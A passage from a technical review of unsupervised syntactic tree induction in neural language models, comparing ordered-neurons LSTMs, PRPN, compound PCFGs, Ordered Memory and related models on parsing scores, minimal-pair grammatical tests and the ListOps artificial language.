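The tuned ordered network and Zhang's networks have similar overall scores, 48.1 and 46.4. But the tuned version found 51.2 per cent of subordinate clauses and 41.0 per cent of verb phrases, while Zhang's networks found 20.8 and 55.5 per cent. The different test sentences are unlikely to explain such large gaps, so the settings probably matter. The tendency to split before verbs may therefore come from the published settings and not from ordered cells in general.

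The result also weakens Zhang's explanation. The tuned network and the PRPN both read from left to right, and both recovered about half of the subordinate clauses. The compound PCFG, which uses the whole sentence to choose a tree, recovered only five percentage points more. All four models found far fewer verb phrases and subordinate clauses than right-branching trees did.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the trees help predict words. They parsed the training text with the best run of each model and used the trees to train a recurrent neural network grammar, a language model that builds a syntax tree as it generates a sentence.

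| Trees used for training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linguists' trees, made binary | 80.6 |
| None (ordinary LSTM) | 86.2 |
| Compound PCFG | 89.8 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 95.2 |

The linguists' trees improved prediction, while the ordered network's trees made it worse. Kim and colleagues note that the ordinary LSTM is equivalent to this kind of grammar with purely right-branching trees. The ordered network's trees are less useful for prediction than right-branching trees, even though they match the linguists' trees better. Further training that let the grammar revise its trees lowered the perplexity from 95.2 to 89.9 and raised the F1 to 55.1, about five points above the F1 of the ordered network that supplied the initial trees.

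### The advantage in Chinese

The ordered network still beats right-branching trees in Chinese, but its lead shrinks from 8.6 points in English to 5.4. The mean and the best of the four runs are only 0.3 points apart, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. However, the right-branching baseline is much weaker in Chinese, and the network's advantage over random trees falls from 28.9 points in English to 9.7.

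The ranking also changes, with the PRPN slightly behind the ordered network in English but five points ahead in Chinese. The PRPN normally uses the same greedy parser as the ordered network, so the parser's bias toward right-branching trees cannot explain the difference between the two, although that bias helps less in a language where such trees are a poor guess.

Part of the reason may be that Kim and colleagues kept the English settings for Chinese, to avoid fitting their methods too closely to one corpus. The ordered network might do better with settings tuned for Chinese. They gave accuracies by phrase type only for English, so it is unclear whether the Chinese lead also comes mainly from noun phrases. A lead of five points in one study is weak evidence that ordered cells find constituents in any language.

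### Trees from other training tasks

If next-word prediction is part of the problem, a different training task might produce better trees. Zhang suggests predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In the translation experiments of Htut and colleagues, the foreign sentence adds information about meaning, but the network still generates words from left to right, so the experiments do not test this idea.

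In German–English translation, the best layer's median F1 was about four points higher than that of a language model trained on the same English text. But the translation model's scores varied far more between restarts, with a standard deviation of 13.5, compared with 1.3 for the language model. The best translation run scored 45.5, only three points above the median, so at least one of the five must have scored very low.

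To check whether the gain depended on seeing the German sentence, Htut and colleagues replaced it with an end-of-sentence marker and parsed the WSJ test set. The best layer of the translation network scored a median of 38.7, and the language model trained on the same English text scored 34.6. The standard deviations were 12.6 and 1.9, so with five runs each, the four-point lead is not firm evidence that translation is the better task.

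Translation quality, by contrast, was stable. Htut and colleagues measured it in BLEU, a score based on overlap with a human translation. When producing whole words, the ordered network had a median score of 28.3, with a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 26.1 for an ordinary LSTM. When the systems produced parts of words, the ordinary LSTM scored slightly higher, 30.7 to 29.9. So networks with very different trees translated about equally well, and Htut and colleagues conclude that translation models can do well without exploiting the tree structure.

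One translation network produced trees that branching bias does not easily explain. Its second layer scored 49.4 and recovered 70.5 per cent of noun phrases, though its trees had an F1 of only 13.6 against right-branching trees. The second layer of the comparable language model scored 38.1, with an F1 of 44.6 against right-branching trees. But 49.4 was the highest second-layer score of the five runs, and the median was 28.5.

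The automatic parser that supplied the reference trees for the translation text makes errors. In *a climate neutral tree*, it grouped *neutral* with *tree*, so a PRPN trained on translation lost credit for correctly grouping *climate* with *neutral*. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* notes that a sentence can have several valid analyses, so a model can also be right without matching the hand-made tree in a corpus.

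Recent work on inducing trees seems to have largely moved away from recurrent language models. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) contrasts two current approaches, extracting trees with large language models and learning explicit grammars, and argues that grammars remain important for languages with little text and for models of how children learn language. The mismatch between prediction and parsing also occurs in learned grammars. The paper describes SemInfo, a training objective that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 because making a grammar better at predicting text does not reliably make its trees more accurate. SemInfo is instead based on how much information a sentence's proposed constituents carry about its meaning.

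## Tests of grammatical judgement and generalisation

The trees of the ordered-neurons LSTM depend partly on the parser that extracts them. Tests of grammatical judgement need no parser, because they use only the probabilities that a language model assigns to sentences. If ordered cells help a network track syntax, the ordered-neurons LSTM should assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones more reliably than an ordinary LSTM does.

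### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The two sentences are identical up to *cabinet*, so the outcome depends mostly on the probability the model gives each verb form. The verb has to agree with *keys*, but the nearest noun is the singular *cabinet*. Linguists call a noun an attractor if it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

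A model that guesses passes half the pairs, so chance is 0.5. If the intervening noun matches the subject in number in half the pairs, a model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun also scores 0.5. A score close to 0.5 may therefore come from a consistent but wrong rule.

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) introduced a collection of such pairs for subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as *herself*, and negative polarity items, which are words such as *any* and *ever* that usually need a negative word in the right position.

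### The original comparison

Shen and colleagues trained an ordered-neurons LSTM and an ordinary LSTM on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia. Both had two layers of 650 units, whereas the published trees came from three-layer networks. The table gives the share of pairs each network judged correctly.

| Test | Ordered-neurons LSTM | Ordinary LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement, short distance** | | |
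| Simple sentence | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| In a clause after a verb such as *said* | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Two short verb phrases joined by *and* | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| In an object relative clause | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| The same, without *that* | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| **Agreement, long distance** | | |
| Two long verb phrases joined by *and* | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Prepositional phrase in between | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Subject relative clause in between | 0.66 | 0.60 |
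| Object relative clause in between | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| The same, without *that* | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| **Reflexive pronouns** | | |
| Simple sentence | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| In a clause after a verb such as *said* | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Across a relative clause | 0.57 | 0.58 |

In *the keys that the guard holds are rusty*, the verb *holds* is in an object relative clause and agrees with *guard*, the noun just before it. The verb *are* has to agree with *keys*, although the whole clause separates them.

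On average, the ordinary LSTM scores about 0.03 higher in the short-distance agreement tests, and the ordered network scores about 0.03 higher in the long-distance ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that the ordered network handles long dependencies better. They suggest that 650 units may be too few for it to hold both long-term and short-term information, which would explain its lower scores at short distances.

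Both networks score low on the long-distance tests. Across an object relative clause, the ordinary LSTM scores 0.02 above chance and the ordered network 0.07, so even the better one fails 43 per cent of the pairs. Reflexive pronouns show the opposite pattern, with the ordered network ahead at short distances and slightly behind across a relative clause. Shen and colleagues report one score per test and do not report variation between training runs, so differences of a few points could be chance. Their code also generated different pairs from those in Marvin and Linzen's study, so the two studies' scores are not strictly comparable.

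The results for negative polarity items are erratic. These tests compare three kinds of sentence, which Hu, Gauthier and colleagues illustrate in a later study:

- A: No managers that respected the guard have had any luck.
- B: The managers that respected no guard have had any luck.
- C: The managers that respected the guard have had any luck.

Only A is grammatical. In B, *no* is inside the relative clause, where it cannot license *any*. Shen and colleagues call this kind of sentence intrusive.

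| Test across a relative clause | Ordered-neurons LSTM | Ordinary LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical (A) against intrusive (B) | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Intrusive (B) against ungrammatical (C) | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Grammatical (A) against ungrammatical (C) | 0.11 | 0.04 |

A score of 0.04 means the network gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability almost every time. The frequency of *the* may explain this. Sentence C has *the* where A and B have *no*, so a network that gives *the* a higher probability than *no* will tend to give C a higher probability too, whatever probability it gives *any*. A and B contain the same words in a different order, so the effect largely cancels out when they are compared, and the ordinary LSTM scores 0.95.

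The ordinary LSTM does far better in that comparison, and also in the equivalent comparison on simple sentences, where it scores 1.00 against 0.18. But Shen and colleagues found that these scores varied unusually widely with the training settings, and they suspect that non-syntactic cues affect them. The scores are therefore too unstable to be evidence for or against either design.

Another weakness of the tests is their small set of hand-chosen verbs. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) used many more and found that language models did poorly on agreement with unlikely verbs, although they usually gave high probability to correct forms overall.

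### Syntactic generalisation across architectures

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, used stricter tests. They compared the probabilities of the critical words instead of whole sentences, and usually required several conditions to hold at once. For negative polarity items they added a fourth version, D, with *no* in both positions. A model passes only if

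$$P_A(\textit{any}) > P_C(\textit{any}), \quad P_D(\textit{any}) > P_B(\textit{any}), \quad P_A(\textit{any}) > P_B(\textit{any})$$

where $P_A(\textit{any})$ is the probability of *any* given the words before it in sentence A. The frequency of *the* no longer affects the result directly. If all 24 orders of the four probabilities are equally likely, five of them satisfy the conditions, so chance is about 21 per cent. (Hu and colleagues print 5/32, or about 16 per cent, which seems to be a slip.)

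The study has 34 test suites, most with 20 to 30 items. They cover agreement, the licensing of pronouns and negative polarity items, and long-distance dependencies. Others test nested clauses, the expectation of a main clause after words such as *although*, and garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong analysis. Chance accuracy across all the suites is about 25 per cent.

Hu and colleagues trained each type of network on four different amounts of newspaper text. One type was the recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which builds trees and in this study learned from trees supplied by a parser. The table gives perplexity on a shared test set.

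| Training text | Ordinary LSTM | Ordered-neurons LSTM | RNNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 98.2 | 71.8 | 122.5 |
| 5 million words | 65.5 | 54.0 | 86.7 |
| 14 million words | 59.1 | 56.4 | 71.1 |
| 42 million words | 57.1 | 56.4 | 69.6 |

In Hu and colleagues' charts of syntactic scores, the ordinary LSTM had the lowest average of the neural models, less than half that of the best, a large pretrained transformer. The RNNG did better than models that learned without trees, so the ordered-neurons LSTM falls between it and the ordinary LSTM. Of these three networks, the RNNG had the best syntactic scores but the worst perplexity.

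This is the most favourable independent result for the ordered-neurons LSTM, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the ordering, because the networks also differed in size. Hu and colleagues used the sizes recommended in the original papers, which were three layers of 1,150 units for the ordered network and two layers of 256 for the ordinary LSTM. On the smallest corpus, the ordered network had 30.8 million parameters and the ordinary LSTM had 13.4 million, so a larger ordinary LSTM might have scored as well.

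Hu and colleagues also inserted irrelevant material before the critical words. For example, they lengthened *the painting that the artist painted deteriorated* by adding *who lived long ago* after *artist*. They highlight that the RNNG's scores were more stable than those of the ordered-neurons LSTM. The ordered cells are meant to protect information about an unfinished constituent from intervening words, so this result counts against the design.

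The study concludes that architecture affects syntactic generalisation more than the amount of training text does, at least between 1 and 42 million words. The RNNG matched a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as much text. However, the architectures also differed in ways other than structure. The transformers split words into parts using a vocabulary from a much larger corpus, and in preliminary tests their syntactic scores fell sharply when their input was whole words instead.

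### A choice between two rules

Minimal pairs cannot always show which rule a network has learned. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on examples that fit two rules equally well, then tested the networks on sentences where the rules give different results.

The first task was to turn a statement into a question. *The zebra does chuckle* becomes *Does the zebra chuckle?*, which fits either of two rules:

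- **Hierarchical:** move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.
- **Linear:** move the first auxiliary to the front.

The rules differ when a relative clause follows the subject. From *your zebras that don't dance do chuckle*, the hierarchical rule produces *Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?* and the linear rule produces *Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?*

The networks were trained to copy sentences of this type, but never to turn them into questions. The 100,000 training examples came from an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 75 words. One recurrent network, the encoder, read the statement, and another, the decoder, produced the output.

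The second task was to change the past tense to the present. In *my zebra by the yaks swam*, the verb becomes *swims* if it agrees with its subject and *swim* if it agrees with the nearest noun. McCoy and colleagues used a second task because a network might prefer the hierarchical rule in one task for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. This happened with one network without tree structure, which scored 0.78 on questions but 0.00 on tense.

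They trained each network 100 times from different random starts. In the table, "ordinary test" is the share of sentences of familiar types that the network got completely right, and "hierarchical" is the share of new sentences for which the first word or main verb of the network's output followed the hierarchical rule. All figures are medians. The tree networks and the bracket experiment used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs.

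| Network | Questions, ordinary test | Questions, hierarchical | Tense, ordinary test | Tense, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Tree network, correct trees | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Tree network, right-branching trees | – | 0.05 | – | 0.07 |
| Sequential GRU, brackets in the text | – | 0.35 | – | 0.00 |

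The ordered-neurons LSTM learned both tasks but followed the linear rule about 95 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the ordinary LSTM. The networks nearly always began the question with one of the two auxiliaries, so a score of 0.05 here does not mean that they failed to learn.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that hierarchical processing alone does not produce a preference for hierarchical rules. The two controls at the bottom of the table support this conclusion. A tree network with right-branching trees went back to the linear rule, so the trees have to be correct. Right-branching trees never group *your zebras that don't dance* into a unit, so the network has no structural way to skip the auxiliary inside it. Brackets in the text did not help enough either, although they contained the same information as the correct trees.

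The sequential networks could also learn the hierarchical rule. When the training examples included sentences that showed which rule was correct, a sequential GRU and the tree network both produced the right first word every time, whichever rule the examples supported. The networks differ only in which rule they learn when the examples fit either one.

McCoy and colleagues explain the ordered network's result by citing Dyer and colleagues, who found that an ordinary LSTM yields trees almost as good as the ordered network's. This finding fits the two networks' near-identical scores. But it does not explain why whatever structure the networks recover had so little effect here, since both networks' trees were far better than random ones.

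Zhang found that verbs trigger deep erasing in both main and subordinate clauses. This suggests a more specific reason, because the hierarchical question rule depends on telling the two kinds of clause apart. The link is speculative, because Zhang studied networks trained on newspaper text, and McCoy and colleagues do not report the trees their own networks produced.

The study's broader claim, that a hierarchical preference may require built-in syntactic structure, applies to networks trained from scratch on a narrow task. But Mueller, Frank and colleagues concluded in 2022 that pretraining gives sequence-to-sequence models such a preference (*Pre-training Imparts a Hierarchical Inductive Bias to Sequence-to-sequence Models*).

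In a third independent test, Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal (2020) trained several types of recurrent network only on sentences with at least one attractor (*Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well*). A network that had learned to find the subject should do at least as well on sentences without attractors, but several types, including the ordered-neurons LSTM, did poorly on them. They conclude that the networks had fitted the peculiarities of the hard sentences instead of learning the agreement rule.

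### Readable structure and structure in use

A network can produce a correct tree without using that structure in its grammatical judgements. In *the keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the main split should come just before *are*, and a large forget depth at *are* puts it there. But the ordered-neurons LSTM computes that depth only after reading *are*, when it has already assigned probabilities to *are* and *is* based on its state after *cabinet*. The depth that produces the main split can therefore affect only the predictions for later words.

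The network's choice of verb depends on whether the plural number of *keys* survives the erasing at *to*, *the* and *cabinet*, and whether the network then uses it in its prediction. A correct tree indicates that the network erased more at *are* than at those three words, but not which cells stored the number or whether the network used it. The number might also survive in the output state after the cells that stored it have been cleared.

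Conversely, the greedy parser might return a poor tree for a sentence that the network judges correctly. An ordinary LSTM could store whether the subject is singular or plural in a single cell and keep it until the verb arrives. In a layer of 950 cells, that cell can change the total amount erased by at most 1 out of 950, so it might have little effect on the tree.

Research on transformers shows that the connection between a network's internal syntactic structure and its grammatical judgements can be loose. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 transformers with probes, which are small models trained on annotated sentences to recover syntactic links between words from a network's internal vectors. It then compared the probes' accuracy with the networks' scores on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs.

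The accuracy of the best-known type of probe explained about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP scores between networks, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues also took individual sentences from four difficult test sets and checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the network had preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results agreed in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most networks.

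One phenomenon, the agreement of pronouns with the nouns they refer to, showed a significant correlation. But a control probe, trained to recover similarities between word meanings instead of syntax, predicted scores on irregular word forms, which was equally unexpected. An isolated correlation is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the structure a probe finds.

The transformers may still use syntactic structure despite these results, since a probe may miss the form in which a network stores it. A more direct test is to change the structure inside a trained network and see whether its predictions change. Neither Shen and colleagues nor McCoy and colleagues report such an experiment on the ordered-neurons LSTM.

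*Explicitly Modeling Syntax in Language Models* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduced Syntactic Ordered Memory, a later network that learns from annotated trees. Before each word, it predicts where the word will attach to the tree so far, and uses that decision to predict the word. This avoids the timing problem of forget depth. When the researchers replaced the network's own decisions with those from the annotated trees, its perplexity on Penn Treebank fell from 77.7 to 60.9, so the tree clearly affects its predictions. Part of the drop may come from hints about the coming words, because the annotators had seen the whole sentence.

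The quality of the trees also affected this network's grammatical judgements. On the test suites of Hu and colleagues, it scored 0.614 after training on real trees and 0.513 after training on left-branching ones. Its average score was higher than those of the ordered-neurons LSTM and the RNNG. But it needed annotated trees to improve on the ordered-neurons LSTM, so the result does not show that a network can find useful structure by itself.

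Newer models have returned to learning trees from text alone. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained three of them on about 100 million words of English each. One of these, the Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer, builds a vector for each phrase in its tree and uses these vectors to generate text. It was the most consistent of the three and did best on minimal pairs, although none was best on every measure. All three produced noticeably different structures when Arps and colleagues retrained them on the same text from new random starts.

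## Artificial languages whose trees are known

If a network produces a poor tree for an English sentence, it may be unable to find the structure, or it may do its task well enough without that structure. The reference tree may also be open to dispute. An artificial language avoids these problems because its designer chooses the grammar and can make the right answer depend on the right tree.

### Classifiers that did well with poor trees

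In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) studied RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel, the two latent tree models whose trees for newspaper sentences were no better than chance. Both build a vector for a sentence by merging neighbouring words and phrases two at a time. They learn which ones to merge from the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RL-SPINN learns its merges by trial and error (reinforcement learning). ST-Gumbel scores every neighbouring pair, merges the best one, and trains with a variant of the straight-through estimator.

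ST-Gumbel classified 69.5 per cent of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than an ordinary LSTM (69.1). But its trees from different restarts agreed with one another at an F1 of only 49.9, compared with 32.6 for random trees. It grouped the first two words together in 77 per cent of sentences, which produced units such as *Kings frequently*. RL-SPINN was much more consistent, but only because it learned to produce left-branching trees for almost every sentence.

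A control experiment suggests why the trees could be so poor. A network that merged words according to a parser's trees scored 68.2 per cent, and the same network with random trees scored 68.0. In both cases a small recurrent network had already added context to each word's vector. Without this step, the parser's trees gave an advantage of 1.4 points. Learning good trees would therefore have improved a network's score on this task very little.

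### A task that depends on the tree

Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, designed a language to find out whether such models could learn to parse when they had to. A ListOps expression contains nested lists of single digits, and each list begins with an operation: MAX, MIN, MED (the median) or SM (the last digit of the sum). The network has to give the value of the whole expression, which is also a single digit. For example:

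`[MIN 8 [MAX 3 6 ] 7 ]`

The inner list has the value 6, so the answer is the minimum of 8, 6 and 7, which is 6. A network that ignored the nesting and took the minimum of all four digits would answer 3.

The reference tree merges two items at a time, from left to right within each list.

| Merge | Result |
|---|---|
| MIN with 8 | unfinished MIN list, smallest so far 8 |
| MAX with 3 | unfinished MAX list, largest so far 3 |
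| that MAX list with 6 | unfinished MAX list, largest so far 6 |
| that MAX list with its closing bracket | 6 |
| the unfinished MIN list with this 6 | unfinished MIN list, smallest so far 6 |
| that MIN list with 7 | unfinished MIN list, smallest so far 6 |
| that MIN list with its closing bracket | 6 |

No step needs more information than one list contains. But a network that reads from left to right has to store the unfinished MIN list while it processes the MAX list, and deeper nesting leaves more lists unfinished at once. A large enough recurrent network could store them all, but it would then be tracking the same nesting as the tree. Nangia and Bowman know of no effective strategy that differs greatly from the reference trees.

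The models were trained on 90,000 expressions. The table gives means over four runs, except for the tree-structured LSTM, which received the correct trees and has a single published score.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | F1 against the correct trees | F1 between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-structured LSTM, correct trees | 98.7 | – | – |
| Ordinary LSTM | 71.5 | – | – |
| RL-SPINN | 60.7 | 39.8 | 30.8 |
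| ST-Gumbel | 57.6 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| Random trees | – | 24.2 | 30.1 |

Both tree-learning models did worse than the ordinary LSTM, even with 990,000 training examples. Their trees agreed between runs hardly more than random trees do, and RL-SPINN's F1 against the correct trees ranged from 18.5 to 71.1. The LSTM got about seven in ten answers right without solving the task, so only near-perfect accuracy is good evidence that a network has found the structure.

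Nangia and Bowman suggest that these models may be incapable of learning to parse. Later work suggests that the problem is the training method. The model in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics* (2019) also learns its merges by reinforcement learning, but it keeps the parser's weights separate and uses a more stable algorithm. It reached 99.2 per cent, but without that algorithm it did only about as well as RL-SPINN.

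In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) blame ST-Gumbel's failure on its biased gradient. They replaced its single choice at each merge with a search that keeps five candidate analyses, and accuracy rose from 74.9 to 99.4 per cent. The search also lets the model recover from early mistakes, so the bias may not explain the whole gain.

### The ordered-neurons LSTM on logical formulas

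The ordered-neurons paper used another artificial language, which has six words (*a* to *f*) and the operators *and*, *or* and *not*. The network reads two formulas and has to choose which of seven logical relations holds between them, such as entailment (*a* entails *a or b*). Shen and colleagues trained an ordered-neurons LSTM and an ordinary LSTM, each with one layer of 400 units, on formulas with up to six operations, and tested them on formulas with up to twelve. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the lengths not seen in training.

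| Operations | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 91 | 87 | 85 | 81 | 78 | 75 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 88 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 71 | 69 |
| Lead | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

Both networks were almost perfect on formulas with up to three operations. Beyond six, the ordered network's lead roughly doubled, though not steadily. The scores include no measure of variation between runs.

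The ordered network's lead did not carry over to new combinations of operators. In three further tests, the training set left out certain formulas with negation, such as those containing *and (not a)*. On the missing formulas, the ordered network did worse than the ordinary LSTM in the easiest test (70 per cent against 84) and barely better in the other two (63 against 60, and 60 against 59).

Shen and colleagues do not report the ordered network's trees for these formulas. Its better scores on long formulas might come from finding the right groups, or just from having some cells that hold information longer.

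### Ordered Memory

*Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea of ranking by replacing the ranked cells with $N$ ranked slots, each of which can hold a vector for a whole group of words. One set of slots, $M$, is a stack of earlier groups, and the other, $\hat{M}$, contains candidate groups that end with the latest word.

At each new word, an attention mechanism compares the word's vector $\tilde{x}_t$ with the candidates from the previous step and gives each slot $i$ a probability $p_t^i$. As in cumax, the network then adds these probabilities up, here in both directions:

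$$\overrightarrow{\pi}_t^i = \sum_{j \le i} p_t^j, \qquad \overleftarrow{\pi}_t^i = \sum_{j \ge i} p_t^j$$

The sums control how the network updates the stack and builds new candidates:

$$M_t^i = (1 - \overleftarrow{\pi}_t^i)\, M_{t-1}^i + \overleftarrow{\pi}_t^i\, \hat{M}_{t-1}^i$$
$$\hat{M}_t^i = (1 - \overrightarrow{\pi}_t^i)\, \tilde{x}_t + \overrightarrow{\pi}_t^i\, \text{cell}(M_t^i, \hat{M}_t^{i-1})$$

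where $\hat{M}_t^0 = \tilde{x}_t$. Suppose all the probability falls on one slot. The candidate in that slot moves onto the stack, the slots above it stay as they were, and the contents of the slots below it no longer matter. The new word merges with the group in the selected slot, the result merges with the group in the next slot up, and so on to the top.

With three slots, the network has two options when it reads *fell* after *factory payrolls*:

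| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates before *fell* | payrolls | payrolls | [factory payrolls] |
| **Option 1: select slot 3** | | | |
| Stack | unused | unused | [factory payrolls] |
| New candidates | fell | fell | [ [factory payrolls] fell ] |
| **Option 2: select slot 2** | | | |
| Stack | unused | payrolls | factory |
| New candidates | fell | [payrolls fell] | [ factory [payrolls fell] ] |

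Selecting slot 3 closes the noun phrase before *fell* joins it. In practice the attention is soft, so slots can contain mixtures of these groups.

As with the ordered cells, selecting a high slot clears everything below it. The main addition is the composition cell, a small network that takes the vectors of two neighbouring groups and returns one vector for their combination. It computes a new vector from the two inputs, and three gates set how much of each input and of the new vector to include. Every merge uses the same weights, so what the cell learns about *and* in a short formula also applies in a long one. The ordered-neurons LSTM has no separate operation for combining two finished groups.

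The network's tree is also easier to extract. At each word, the slot with the highest probability determines how many merges to make before adding the word to the stack, as in a shift-reduce parser, a standard left-to-right parsing method. The tree is approximate because this procedure keeps only the most probable slot from the soft attention, but it follows the network's own merges and does not need the greedy parser.

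### Accuracy and recovered trees

On the logical formulas, Ordered Memory was as accurate as a network that used the same cell and was given the correct trees. Shen and colleagues also replaced the cell with a simpler one from an earlier tree-structured network. The table shows percentage accuracy by number of operations.

| Network | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Memory | 98 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 93 | 92 |
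| Same cell, correct trees | 98 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 92 |
| Ordered Memory, simpler cell | 69 | 67 | 65 | 61 | 57 | 53 |
| Simpler cell, correct trees | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 96 |

The simpler cell works very well when the trees are given, but Ordered Memory with that cell does worse than an ordinary LSTM. Ranked slots alone were evidently not enough to learn the task, and the choice of cell seems to matter most when the network has to find the trees itself.

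Ordered Memory also did much better on the formulas with missing combinations, scoring 94, 91 and 81 per cent. Over five runs, its trees had a mean F1 of 84.3 against the correct ones, with a standard deviation of 14.4, although accuracy hardly varied. Shen and colleagues explain that the network grouped consecutive operations differently in different runs without changing the result. For example, *(a and b) and c* means the same as *a and (b and c)*. A lower F1 can therefore reflect a different grouping with the same meaning, even in a language whose trees are known.

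Even a network that does not infer trees can do fairly well on these formulas. Chowdhury and Caragea put Ordered Memory's cell into a plain network that merges words strictly from left to right. It scored 93.0 per cent on formulas with eight operations and 80.6 on those with twelve. Ordered Memory scored 97.5 and 93.4 in their tests, while the ordered-neurons LSTM's published scores were 87 and 75. The training settings may have differed, but a better cell seems to have helped more here than ordering did.

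The models differ more clearly on ListOps. Ordered Memory scored 99.97 per cent, and its trees had an F1 of 100. Borisov, D'Iorio and Hyacinthe (2023) reproduced the accuracy in *Ordered Memory Baselines*, reaching 99.93 per cent. When they trained on only 20,000 of the 90,000 examples, accuracy fell to 61.2 per cent, below the ordinary LSTM's score with the full set. The design makes the trees learnable, but the model still has to learn them from data. The original comparison did not include the ordered-neurons LSTM, so it is unclear whether ranked cells without a composition cell could solve ListOps.

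Chowdhury and Caragea also tested much longer expressions, after training on expressions of at most 100 symbols. The table gives median accuracy in per cent over three runs.

| Length in symbols | 200–300 | 500–600 | 900–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Memory | 99.6 | 92.7 | 76.9 |
| Same cell, left to right | 33.9 | 20.2 | 15.1 |
| Same cell, correct trees | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |

The left-to-right network, which did well on the formulas, falls close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Ordered Memory does far better but is unstable. In ten restarts on another ListOps training set, its accuracy on the longest expressions averaged 61.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 29.1. Chowdhury and Caragea suggest that small errors from the soft updates build up over long inputs. The model from *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks* (2021) scored 98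 per cent at that length in their tests, so the drop is avoidable. However, *Recursion in Recursion* (2023) notes that most neural networks struggle with ListOps.

High accuracy does not always come from better trees, even on ListOps. When models trained on lists of at most five items were tested on lists of ten, Ordered Memory scored 84.2 per cent, while the network with the correct trees scored 80.5. Chowdhury and Caragea conclude that parsing alone cannot explain Ordered Memory's performance. Shen and colleagues' direct check of the trees was therefore important.

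### From lists to English

Ordered Memory is good evidence that a recurrent network can learn to find trees without being shown any, provided that the answers it is trained on depend on those trees. ListOps answers depend on them strongly, and a model given the correct trees scores about 27 points higher than an ordinary LSTM. By contrast, in the sentence-classification experiment of Williams and colleagues, replacing a parser's trees with random ones lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

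Chowdhury and Caragea's results on English are similar. Their left-to-right network and Ordered Memory are 62 points apart on the longest ListOps expressions, but they scored 71.2 and 72.5 per cent on a standard test of whether one English sentence follows from another, and 52.2 and 52.3 per cent on a five-way sentiment task. Networks that differ greatly in their ability to handle nesting can thus be almost equally good at ordinary English tasks.

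Syntax may help more with predicting the next word than with these tasks, since the linguists' trees improved prediction in Kim and colleagues' experiment with recurrent neural network grammars. But an ordinary LSTM can predict most words well without those trees, and a partly wrong tree does far less harm than in ListOps, where one wrong group can change the answer.

The Ordered Memory paper does not test whether next-word prediction would lead the network to build the same trees as linguists. Its only English task is sentiment classification, and it does not compare the network's English trees with a treebank. Syntactic Ordered Memory, a later language model with a similar memory, learned from annotated trees.

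## H-Net and learned chunks in byte-level models

Most language models read text that a tokeniser, a separate program fixed before training, has cut into common words and pieces of words. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, removed the tokeniser and let the network learn where to cut. Their H-Net (hierarchical network) reads raw bytes (one for an English letter, three for a Chinese character), groups them into chunks and passes one vector per chunk to a higher level.

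Learned segmentation had progressed little in the years between. The Dynamic Pooling Transformer of 2023 could learn boundaries by adding random noise to its decisions, but Hwang and colleagues report that it did worse when it learned boundaries this way than when it cut at spaces or at peaks in uncertainty.

### Recurrent and non-recurrent parts

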